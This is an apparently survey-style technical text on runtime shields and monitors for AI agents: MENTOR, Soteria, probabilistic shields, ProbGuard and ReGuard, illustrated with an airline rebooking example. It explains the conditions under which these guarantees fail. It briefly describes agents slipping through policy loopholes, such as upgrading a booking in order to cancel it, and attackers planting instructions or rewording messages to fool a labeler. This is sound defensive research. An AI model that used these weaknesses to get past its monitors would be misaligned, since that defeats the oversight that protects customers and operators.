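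The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or after the learner and replace unsafe choices. In either position, it interferes as little as possible given the model. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that every action the shield blocks could, in some environment that fits the abstraction, lead to a violation that no later action could prevent.

The abstraction therefore determines how cautious the shield is. The four-state rebooking model has no clock or seat count, so its shield blocks "cancel first" even when the flight is nearly empty and sales won't close for hours. If the model also included the closing time, the number of free seats and a limit on how fast they can sell, the shield might allow it. But if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won under this construction, and the shield stops restricting the agent.

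Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in a grid, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. The car never crashed during training with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. Shielded learners also learned faster in most experiments, though the shield made no difference to the score in the submarine game. They say the main downside is that shields need an approximate model of the environment.

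Replacing unsafe actions works well for a car, where a shield can change "accelerate" to "brake". For a customer service agent, it carries the same risk as repairing a refused call, because the new call may be permitted but not what Mia wants.

### Strategy templates

A safety shield would let the agent stay in `both` forever. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a way to handle obligations without dictating every move. A strategy template marks some of the agent's moves with three kinds of condition:

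- **Unsafe edges** are moves that the agent must never make.
- **Live groups** are sets of moves. If the agent keeps returning to a state where one of these moves starts, it must keep making moves from the group.
- **Co-live edges** are moves that the agent may make only finitely many times.

In the rebooking game, the two calls that lead to `none` are unsafe edges. The two cancellations available in `both` form a live group. The agent may look up fares or check the refund first, but it can't put off both cancellations forever. For a live group *H* whose moves start in the states src(*H*), the condition is

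$$\Box\Diamond\,\mathrm{src}(H) \;\Rightarrow\; \Box\Diamond\,H$$

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and the two together mean "infinitely often".

A template lets the agent choose among many strategies that win the game. For a pure safety rule, it covers every winning strategy, and computing it takes no longer in the worst case than solving the game. If a move becomes unavailable, the agent can often choose another from the same template without recomputing the template. The method can miss solutions in principle, but in all 1,400 benchmark games it found every state from which the agent could win.

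"Infinitely often" sets no deadline, so an agent that was still in `both` at 20:00 would not have violated the live group. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield, tested on a simulated factory robot, that shifts a learned policy's action probabilities towards actions that advance unfinished obligations. A parameter γ sets the strength of the shift, and the user can raise it while the robot is running, for instance when the battery is low.

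### From a written manual to a shield

MENTOR, the October 2026 shield that uses a labeler to read requests and tool results, brings strategy templates to language model agents. It starts from a manual written for people. A language model translates the manual into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Three rules from the travel manual look like this, for a trip from *x* to *y*:

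| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Check the distance before booking | ¬book(x, y) **W** checked(x, y) |
| No flights under 500 km | **G**(short(x, y) → **G** ¬flight(x, y)) |
| Complete the requested booking | **F** booked_ok(x, y) |

**W** forbids bookings until the distance check happens, and permanently if it never does. **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". The third rule obliges the agent to act, since it could satisfy the other two by checking the distance and stopping. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a short trip from Toronto to one city doesn't rule out flights to another.

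Three language model agents do the translation. The first writes the formulas. The second reads the manual, invents sequences of tool calls and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these labels with the formulas' results, and when they differ, the first agent revises the formulas or disputes the label. The third agent coordinates the work and settles any remaining disagreements. As with round-trip translation, agreement doesn't prove the formulas correct, a limit that Anand and colleagues acknowledge.

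Results can depend heavily on which model writes the specification. In Operations, a domain that includes tasks such as installing software, an agent based on Qwen3 completed 64% of tasks in all three attempts when Claude Opus 5 had written the specification. The figure was 68% with a specification by gpt-5.5 and 34% with one by Claude Sonnet. In the retail domain, specifications by the same three models led to results between 39% and 46%.

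MENTOR then turns the formulas into a game graph. Each state records what the agent still has to do, and the environment determines the result of each call. A strategy template marks every tool in every state as unsafe, progressing or neither. At the start of the travel task, both booking tools are unsafe and the distance check is progressing. Once the distance tool reports 700 km, booking a flight becomes progressing. The call `done`, which ends the task, is unsafe until a booking succeeds.

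The graph covers only the choice of tool, because arguments such as names and dates have too many possible values. Separate rules cover the arguments:

$$\mathrm{class} = \text{business} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{business\_allowed}(h, x, y)$$

Here *h* is the history of the task so far, which determines whether business class is allowed on the route. Ordinary code checks the values the agent proposes. If they fail, the solver Z3 searches for values that satisfy the rules. For a forbidden business-class booking, it can return the same flight in economy.

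### Advice in the prompt or pressure on the tokens

MENTOR can deliver its verdict in two ways. The prompt shield replaces a blocked call's result with text containing the relevant passage from the manual and a specific call to make instead. After an allowed call, it adds a reminder of any unfinished obligations and suggests a way to make progress.

The token shield intervenes while the model is still writing the call. It needs access to the probability *p* of each possible next token, a word or word fragment. Before the model chooses token τ, the shield changes the probabilities to

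$$\tilde p(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ can lead only to unsafe calls}\\ p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ continues a progressing call}\\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and rescales them to add up to one. The boost η was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter *b* starts at 1 and grows with every step in which the agent fails to make the progressing call. Suppose the model gives 10% to a token that starts a progressing call and 90% to one that starts a harmless lookup. The first boost raises the progressing call to 40%, and if the agent chooses the lookup anyway, the next raises it to 55%.

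The token shield limits each argument separately, so the model can still write a forbidden combination of arguments. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before it runs.

A weak model may need a shield that prevents it from writing a forbidden call, as one task shows. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium and check the food inventory before handing over any food. The prompt shield blocked its attempt to give the patient milk and named the inventory check as the next step, but the model repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. With the token shield, it couldn't write the blocked call. It checked the inventory, found cheese and completed the treatment.

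### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks. The strictest measure counts a task only if the agent completes it and follows the manual in all five attempts. The next table shows this measure for two commercial models on MANTRA, a benchmark the same group built, with retail and airline domains adapted from τ²-bench.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no guard | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no guard | Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
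|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Every figure improved, but most have standard errors of six to eight percentage points, so Haiku's small gain in retail could be due to chance. Even with MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini still failed at least one of its five attempts on 60% of the retail tasks.

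Weak models gained most on AgentOrca, the second benchmark. The prompt shield raised Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76% in banking and from 0% to 85% in healthcare. Qwen3.6, the strongest open model in the test, rose from 82% to 90% in banking and from 87% to 92% in healthcare.

MENTOR didn't always beat the other guards. When Qwen3.6 had one attempt per task, AgentSpec beat MENTOR 84% to 79% in Operations and 51% to 49% in retail. AgentSpec's rules came from MENTOR's translation loop, so these comparisons mainly test the shield rather than the translation.

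The third benchmark, SOP-Bench, has a faulty scorer that ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent should look up a patient's insurance and pass the result to a registration tool. The simulated tool returns the right answer whatever the agent enters. When Qwen3 ran unguarded, 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful contained a registration that contradicted the lookups. With the prompt shield, none of these runs did, because MENTOR has a rule against it.

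MENTOR checks only tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it doesn't apply where an agent has to interact with people. An airline therefore couldn't use it unmodified for Mia's chat.

### Checking a whole plan before the first call

Soteria, published in November 2026, has the agent write a plan and checks it before any tool runs. It has two kinds of rules. A tool contract gives a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result, such as "returns a confirmation number". A policy specification applies to the whole trace, such as "before every cancellation, a check on the same reservation must have shown that nobody has flown".

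A language model drafts both kinds of rule from the policy and the tools' documentation, and people then correct them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three domains and produced 98 policy specifications. He and colleagues corrected wrong specifications and added missing ones while auditing their experimental results, so they finalized the rules that define a violation after seeing what the agents did.

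Soteria's plans are guarded transition systems, which work like flowcharts. Each state is a stage of the work, each transition can call a tool, and a guard condition determines which transition the agent may take. A plan for cancelling R1 might look like this:

1. `LOOKUP`: get the reservation, then go to `CHECK_AGE`.
2. `CHECK_AGE`: calculate the hours since booking, then go to `CHECK_RULES`.
3. `CHECK_RULES`: go to `DO_CANCEL` if the result is at most 24, and otherwise to `NOT_PERMITTED`.
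4. `DO_CANCEL`: cancel the reservation, then go to `DONE`.

To check the plan, Soteria works out what must be true of the plan's variables at each state *s*. It writes this knowledge as a formula Σ(*s*), built from the guards passed and the postconditions of the tools called on the way. It then hands several conditions to Dafny, a program that proves statements about code. If a transition with guard *g* calls tool *a* with arguments *v*, the tool's precondition *P<sub>a</sub>* must hold:

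$$\Sigma(s) \land g \;\Rightarrow\; P_a(v)$$

The plan also must not reach a dead end, so at least one of the guards *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g<sub>n</sub>* that lead out of a state has to be true:

$$\Sigma(s) \;\Rightarrow\; g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n$$

`CHECK_RULES` passes this test because every number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. Dafny also checks that the agent can reach each state.

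For the policy specifications, Soteria adds an imaginary log of calls to the plan and requires every rule to hold wherever the plan can end. The example fails this requirement because, on the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no check that nobody has flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the planner receives a message naming the broken rule and can try again up to eight times.

Common procedures such as cancelling or refunding become sub-plans, which Soteria verifies once and then treats like single tools. In a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

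Whether this process catches the rebooking mistake depends on the contract for `book`. If the contract guarantees a confirmed booking, a plan that cancels R1 and then books the later flight satisfies every rule, and Dafny accepts it. If the contract also allows `book` to return "sold out", the plan needs a branch for that case. Mia has no booking on that branch, so the plan violates a rule that she must end up with one, and Dafny rejects it. A plan that books first passes, because it can stop after "sold out" with R1 intact.

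### The runtime monitor and recovery

Sometimes no plan passes every check, and Soteria uses the best partly verified one. The agent may also stray from any plan. A runtime monitor therefore also uses ordinary code to check the relevant rules before each tool call, and blocks the call if it would break one. If a tool's result violates its postcondition, Soteria stops the task, because the plan's proof assumed that the postcondition would hold.

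After a block, the agent sees a worklist, the remaining part of the plan. The worklist shrinks as results arrive. For example, if R1 turns out to be 19 hours old, the `NOT_PERMITTED` branch disappears. In this mode, the agent may still make calls outside the plan, such as looking up another reservation for Mia, if they break no rules. A strict mode for high-stakes work allows only the steps in the plan.

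The monitor doesn't look ahead the way a safety game does. Suppose the airline writes its rebooking rule as an obligation to book the new flight after cancelling the old one. Soteria checks obligations when the task ends, so if the agent departs from its plan and cancels first, the monitor allows the call. For the monitor to block it, the rule's author has to foresee the problem and write "book before cancelling" instead.

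### Soteria's results and costs

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks with files, documents and command lines from the Toolathlon benchmark. In the columns without a guard, the first figure is the share of tasks completed, and the figure in brackets is the share completed without breaking a rule. Soteria's single figure gives both shares.

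| Model | Airline, no guard | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no guard | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, no guard | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% (34%) | 60% | 27% (20%) | 35% | 12% (2%) | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% (28%) | 62% | 38% (34%) | 46% | 14% (2%) | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% (30%) | 70% | 39% (32%) | 56% | 16% (5%) | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% (52%) | 88% | 54% (47%) | 90% | 30% (12%) | 19% |

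Soteria had no violations in any of these runs, which again follows largely from its design. The strongest result is the increase in completed customer service tasks, especially for Claude Opus 4.6 in retail. Without a guard, this model often gathered everything it needed and then transferred the customer to staff instead of making the change. The plan specified which change to make and when.

On Toolathlon, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a guard. Soteria still does better on tasks completed without a violation, but that measure depends on rules the researchers wrote themselves, such as reading every file back after writing it. Gemini wrote 281 files without a guard and 62 with Soteria, so compliance may have improved partly because agents did less.

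These figures come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

An ablation, in which the researchers added one part of the system at a time, shows where the gains came from. Success here means completing an airline task without a violation:

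| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, success | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plus verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plus sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Plus runtime monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Without the monitor, verifying the plans changed little, as one would expect if the agents often strayed from them. The table doesn't show how well the monitor would do without a plan. The nearest comparison is AgentSpec, which used Soteria's specifications in its own rule format. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec completed 60% of the airline tasks, the same share as Soteria, but it completed only 50% without a violation.

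Planning is expensive in conversations because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Compared with using no guard, it raised the average cost of an airline task from 3.1 cents to 12.5 with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 32 cents to 80 with Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria was cheaper than no guard on those. With Opus, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

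### Obligations, stuck agents and predicted effects

Neither system can force an agent to act, but both make stopping early harder. MENTOR refuses `done` while an obligation is open. Because the agent might never fulfil it, the shield gives up after a set number of calls, which was 25 on MANTRA. If the later flight is full, for example, "eventually book it" can't succeed, and a failed attempt doesn't fulfil the obligation, so the manual's translation has to include an alternative, such as keeping the old flight. Soteria checks before the first call that the planned steps include every required follow-up, and can reject a plan that omits one. If the agent then abandons an accepted plan, Soteria detects the open obligation only at the end.

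Both systems also suggest what a blocked agent can do next, which many guards don't. In 20 runs of the task with the forbidden business-class flight, AgentSpec blocked the booking 13 times without suggesting an alternative, and 5 of those runs ended with no flight. DynaGuard did worse on a different booking, where it blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because its language model wrongly treated each one as needing the customer's confirmation. LeanGuard's feedback gives only a hint, while MENTOR supplies a complete call that the agent can copy. Soteria's worklist contains all the remaining steps, which helps when there are several, but the agent still has to choose the next one.

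Advice of this kind can also lead an agent through a loophole. In one airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since business-class reservations are eligible for cancellation. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their formal rule requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent could satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade and checking that nobody had flown. Looking ahead can't prevent this workaround, because no rule in the specification forbids the outcome.

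Soteria's proof assumes that every tool has the effects its contract specifies, so a plan that passed can still fail as soon as a tool behaves differently. MENTOR waits for each result and then moves to the matching state of its game, so it needs a list of possible results but not a prediction of which will occur. However, the environment in that game moves only in response to calls. If sales closed between two calls, the model would have to represent that some other way, for instance as a possible failure of `book`.

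A guard can also use a language model to predict an action's outcome, which requires no symbolic model of the tools. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In office-style digital tasks, rule-following scores rose for all four when the guard blocked actions with bad predicted outcomes, for example from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B. In simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three. With the guard, token use was about six times as high in the digital tasks and three times as high in the household ones.

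The forecasts often missed risky actions and became less reliable further into the future. Some of the safety gains persisted even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider. A safety game covers every outcome in its model and uses no tokens at runtime, but it can't account for an outcome that its author left out. A language model can sometimes predict such an outcome, so its forecasts would be more useful for helping an author find missing outcomes than as the final check on Mia's cancellation.

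## When a guarantee proved in the model holds in the real environment

In the rebooking game, the shield never lets sales close while Mia is without a booking. But the proof covers only the model's four states, which leave out thousands of facts in the airline's systems. Whether Mia really keeps a seat depends on how well the model's states and moves match what can happen at the airline.

### Four conditions

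Let an abstraction *h* map each real state *x* to a model state *h*(*x*). For example, *h* maps every situation in which Mia holds both R1 and the later flight to `both`, whatever meal she has ordered. Let *W* be the safe region that the safety game computes. It contains no state that the model marks as a violation. In every state in *W*, the shield allows at least one action, and every allowed action and every modelled environment move leads only to states in *W*. Doing nothing counts as an action, because a moving car keeps moving when the driver does nothing.

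The guarantee carries over to the real environment under four conditions:

1. **The model marks every violation.** If *x* breaks the rule, the model marks *h*(*x*) as a violation.
2. **The model lists every outcome.** If action *a* can turn *x* into *x′*, then *h*(*x′*) is among the outcomes that the model lists for *a* in *h*(*x*).
3. **The model includes every outside change.** If anything other than the agent can turn *x* into *x′*, then either *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*) or the model has an environment move from *h*(*x*) to *h*(*x′*).
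4. **The fallback works.** Whenever *h*(*x*) is in *W*, the agent can really carry out at least one of the actions that the shield allows there.

The guard must also know the current model state, and every consequential action must pass through it.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the real system starts in a state that maps into *W* and is still in such a state after *t* steps. If the agent acts next, it has an allowed action that it can carry out, because the fallback works, and the guard lets no other action through. All the modelled outcomes of that action are in *W*, and the real outcome is one of them. If something else changes the state, the model includes that change, which also stays in *W*. Either way,

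$$h(x_t)\in W \;\Rightarrow\; h(x_{t+1})\in W$$

so every state that the system reaches maps into *W*. Since *W* contains no marked violation and the model marks every real one, the rule holds throughout. The same proof works for rules about sequences, such as checking the flight records before a cancellation, if the state records the relevant history.

### Breaking one condition at a time

Each of the following changes to the rebooking example breaks a different condition.

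Suppose the airline stores a place on a waiting list as a reservation with the status "waitlisted". The model has only one fact for holding a booking, so *h* treats the waiting-list entry as a booking. The agent requests the later flight, the guard records `both`, and the agent cancels R1. When sales close, Mia is on the waiting list but has no seat. The model represents both a safe state and this unsafe one as `new`, so it doesn't mark a violation, and looking further ahead wouldn't help.

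Suppose the airline adds a tool that exchanges R1 for a later flight. The model lists two outcomes: Mia gets the new booking, or the flight is full and she keeps R1. But if a partner airline operates the later flight, the tool gives up R1 before requesting a seat from the partner. If the partner refuses, Mia ends up in `none`, which the model doesn't list as an outcome. This is an example of the qualification problem, because the exchange works as modelled only on the airline's own flights, and the model omits that condition.

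Changes made outside the agent can also break the guarantee. Suppose an overnight program treats two bookings by one customer for the same day as suspected fraud and deletes both. Mia goes from `both` to `none` without any call by the agent. The model uses the usual answer to the frame problem, which is that facts stay the same unless an action's listed effects change them, but here the program changed Mia's bookings. Because the agent's own booking triggered the deletion, this is also a delayed case of the ramification problem.

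Finally, suppose the model includes the closing time, the number of free seats and a limit on how fast they can sell. With three hours left and 50 seats free, the shield may let the agent cancel R1 first, because in the model the agent can still book the later flight in time. But the booking service is down for maintenance until sales close. The unlisted condition, that the service must be running, applies to the booking call, which the agent hasn't proposed yet, so checking the cancellation's preconditions wouldn't reveal the problem.

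Some of these failures give a warning. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a run under their shield can break the specification only after the environment does something the abstraction rules out. A guard can therefore treat the first contradiction of the model as an alarm. When the exchange tool leaves Mia in `none`, the alarm may come hours before sales close, while an employee can still find her a seat. But the alarm comes too late if the step that contradicts the model also does the harm. The waiting list never triggers the alarm, because everything the guard observes fits the model.

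### Why adding outcomes is safe but costly

A modeler who isn't sure whether an event can happen can include it in the model anyway. A strategy that avoids violations when more events are possible also avoids them when fewer are. Adding an event therefore never enlarges the safe region, and the new shield allows only actions that the old one allowed.

In the rebooking game, adding the overnight deletion turns `both` into a losing state. The shield then blocks the new booking, and Mia has to stay with R1. If the model also lets the airline cancel flights, `old` and `new` can turn into `none` as well, so no safe state is left. The shield then can't approve any action, including doing nothing. The theorem is still true, but no starting state meets its conditions.

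Adding outcomes also doesn't help when the model lacks the terms to tell two situations apart. For the waiting list, the model's author has to either split `new` into two states or mark all of it as a violation. The second option would also block customers with confirmed seats from giving up their old booking.

One option is to model more detail, such as how the airline rebooks passengers whose flights it cancels. Other options are to narrow the rule to the agent's own actions or to accept a small probability of a violation.

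### What a simple precondition check needs

A precondition check is meant to guarantee only that no forbidden call runs. If the guard reads the live state before each call, this guarantee requires only a version of the condition on marking violations: whenever the policy forbids a call, at least one of the call's preconditions must be false in the model. Leo's case broke this condition because the policy forbade cancelling R3 without his consent, but every listed precondition was true.

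| Claim | Marks every violation | Lists every outcome | Includes every outside change | Fallback works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden call runs (guard reads the live state) | for forbidden calls | not needed | only between check and call | not needed |
| No forbidden call runs (guard predicts the state from effects) | for forbidden calls | needed | needed | not needed |
| The rule always holds (shield) | needed | needed | needed | needed |

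Running the check and the change in a single database transaction removes the remaining requirement in the top row. The airline can then enforce the 24-hour rule without knowing what else `cancel` does, what the overnight program deletes or whether the booking service is running. But this doesn't guarantee that Mia ends up with a seat.

The narrow claim is useful for the airline because many of its rules are about calls. It is much less useful for a car, because a guard could block every forbidden steering command and still let the car roll into a wall.

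### Accepting a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could eventually lead to a violation, however unlikely. If the airline cancels one flight in a thousand, the shield treats a cancellation as if it were certain. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) studies shields that instead keep the probability of a violation below a limit. It uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), models that give the probability of each state an action can lead to.

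A common design blocks an action if its risk is too much higher than that of the safest option. Heck and colleagues show that this guarantees nothing about the total risk, because each action can pass the test while the risks add up to more than the overall limit.

They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with any compliant agent. Suppose an agent is sent at random to state A or state B, with equal probability. In each state, it can choose a harmless action or one that certainly causes a violation, and the limit on the probability of a violation is 50%. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one state stays within the limit, but one that would choose it in both always causes a violation. If the agent proposes the harmful action in A, the shield can't distinguish between these two kinds of agent because it has no information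 about what the agent would have done in B.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that guarantee the limit and can't allow any more agents without breaking it. In their experiments, a version that extends itself while the agent runs was safe and much less restrictive than the cautious alternatives, but it can need a large collection of past situations and choices. All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are correct.

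### Robust shielding with uncertain probabilities

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. They estimate a range for each probability from samples and treat the values within those ranges as chosen by an opponent. The shield must keep the risk below the limit whatever values the opponent chooses.

It does so with a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the agent may still use up. Suppose the agent in state *s* has a budget *y*. When it chooses an action *a*, it also assigns a budget *v*(*s′*) to each possible next state. This may not be lower than the model's bound on the risk from *s′* when the agent plays as safely as it can. For a choice without randomness, the shield requires

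$$\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\;\le\;y$$

where 𝒫(*s*, *a*) contains every set of probabilities that fits the ranges. For example, suppose the budget is 10% and an action leads to a risky state with a probability of at most 20%. The agent may take a 50% budget into the risky state if it takes none into the others, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

This shield never blocks an agent that stays within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the agent has to divide its budget before it knows which state comes next. In the example with A and B, it would have to announce in advance where it might choose the harmful action. A language model agent that only proposes tool calls doesn't do this, so someone would have to build a component that assigns the budgets.

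The central condition of the main theorem about unknown environments is that the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. If they do, every agent that follows the shield breaks the rule with a probability of at most *p*, the initial budget. In the experiments, the ranges were wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence.

Samples can't show that an outcome is impossible, so even with a great deal of data, a list of every possible outcome rests partly on an assumption. If an outcome never occurs in 20,000 trials, a standard 95% interval still allows it a probability of up to about 0.02%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that someone knows which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has at least some known minimum probability.

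The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields, which use ranges instead of single estimates, met the required safety level whenever they could be built. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet that level. A shield that used single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level with small and medium samples. Each safety figure came from only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the measurements.

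An airline can't cancel real reservations thousands of times to collect such data. It could use a test copy of its systems, but the guarantee would then apply to the copy. The airline would still have to show that its live systems behave the same way.

### When the guard isn't sure of the current state

All these shields depend on the guard identifying the current model state correctly. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) consider systems such as an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. They assume that the aircraft's motion is known exactly, and use labelled images to estimate a range for how often the neural network reports each position.

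The shield keeps track of every set of probabilities for the true state that fits the observations so far. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under all of them. In one of their examples, an action is safe only in state 1, and the probability of being in state 1 is between 40% and 60%. The network then gives a reading that occurs 70–90% of the time in state 1 and 20–40% of the time in state 2. In the worst case, the new probability of state 1 is

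$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx 0.54$$

and in the best case it is 0.87. If the shield requires 60%, it blocks the action, even though the action is probably safe.

Computing the exact set of possibilities takes too long, so the shield uses a larger set that is easier to calculate. Like extra outcomes in a safety game, the extra possibilities can only reduce the set of actions the shield allows. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds if the network's true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. Even the easier calculation was too slow for the largest of the four test problems. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger problems, but it lacks this guarantee.

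An airline could estimate similar ranges for a labeler that reads customers' emails. The ranges would apply only to emails like those in the sample, so an attacker who keeps rewording a message until the labeler misreads it can push the error rate far above them.

### Learning the model while the agent acts

An earlier approach, described by Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, starts without a model and builds a shield while the agent learns. The program records sequences of actions and observations and merges situations that have led to the same long continuations. It then solves a safety game on the resulting model and regularly rebuilds the shield. Merging lets the shield block an action the agent has never tried if something similar went wrong elsewhere.

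The program treats actions with unknown results as safe because the agent must try new actions to learn. Until the agent has explored enough, the model therefore omits real outcomes. Waga and colleagues proved that the shield prevents every violation once the learned model covers the real system. The model eventually does so if the agent tries every available action and its episodes are long enough, but the theorem doesn't rule out violations before then.

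In all seven test environments, agents with this shield had the fewest harmful training episodes on average. In car racing, the number fell by about 77%. In a small grid with two robots, it fell from 6,996 to 5,623, or about 20%. However, the best controllers trained with the shield in that grid avoided harm in only 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without it, probably because the shield had blocked some useful exploration.

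Treating unknown actions as safe is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash harms no one. A guard for live reservations should deny unknown actions by default, because even one mistaken cancellation harms a customer.

### ProbGuard's learned forecasts

Other guards learn to forecast violations by an agent that is already in use. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, records an agent's runs and reduces each moment to a few true-or-false facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard counts how often each combination of facts follows another and builds a Markov chain, a model in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. During a new run, it calculates the probability of staying safe and intervenes if this falls below a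 threshold.

The table gives results for a simulated household robot that uses GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the robot or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

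The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, mostly by stopping the robot before it finished. Warnings let the robot complete much more of its work, but it can ignore them.

ProbGuard was also tested on a self-driving system. Its earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, at a threshold of 70%, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, and warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds.

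Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the forecast is probably close to the truth:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat{P}_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{safe}}| \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here *P̂*<sub>safe</sub> is the forecast and *P*<sub>safe</sub> is the true probability. For the forecast to be within 10 percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The researchers used 30 per task, so the theorem doesn't cover the results in the table. Even with enough runs, the true probability could be 80% when the forecast is 90%. The theorem also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't cover a poor choice of facts.

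The Markov chain's forecasts also depend on the particular agent, because the chain describes that agent's behavior as well as its surroundings. If the company changes the language model or an attacker plants an instruction, the old runs may no longer show what the agent will do. A safety game covers every action the agent could take, so its guarantee still holds after such a change, which is one of the main advantages of a formal guard.

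### A guardrail that learns how to recover

For many systems, predicting danger isn't enough, because stopping can itself be dangerous. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a monitor and a fallback together. Their guardrail, ReGuard, uses ideas from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. Let ℓ(*s*) measure how far state *s* is from failure, with negative values for states that have already failed. For a shopping agent with a budget, this could be the amount left to spend. The safety value of a situation *z* is

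$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t)$$

A situation's value measures how close the system comes to failure if the agent does its best to avoid failure from then on. Situations with a value of at least zero play the same role as the safe region *W*. Pandya and colleagues used collisions and other outcomes in a simulator to train a small language model to estimate these values from text, rather than calculating them from a written model.

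In simulated driving, ReGuard steered the car to its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the car's exact state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%, though newer models would probably do better. In a simulated shop, ReGuard kept the cart under a $50 budget from seven of eight starting points, the same number as GPT-4o.

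ReGuard's most serious error is missing cases where its own fallback would fail. The monitor detected only 56% of the proposed actions from which the fallback couldn't have recovered, and it would have allowed the rest, relying on a recovery that didn't work. A proof would have had to establish that the fallback works, whereas the training only made this more likely.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that stops the car when it predicts that the next action will cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as the monitor intervened, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely increased the number of safe arrivals, because the monitor predicted only one action ahead and often intervened too late.

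Advice worked less well than direct control in this study too. A language model played a driver, and when ReGuard gave it spoken-style advice near danger, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. For a driver that listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. In both cases, the researchers gave ReGuard the right manoeuvre, so many of the remaining failures probably came from advice the driver ignored or misunderstood.

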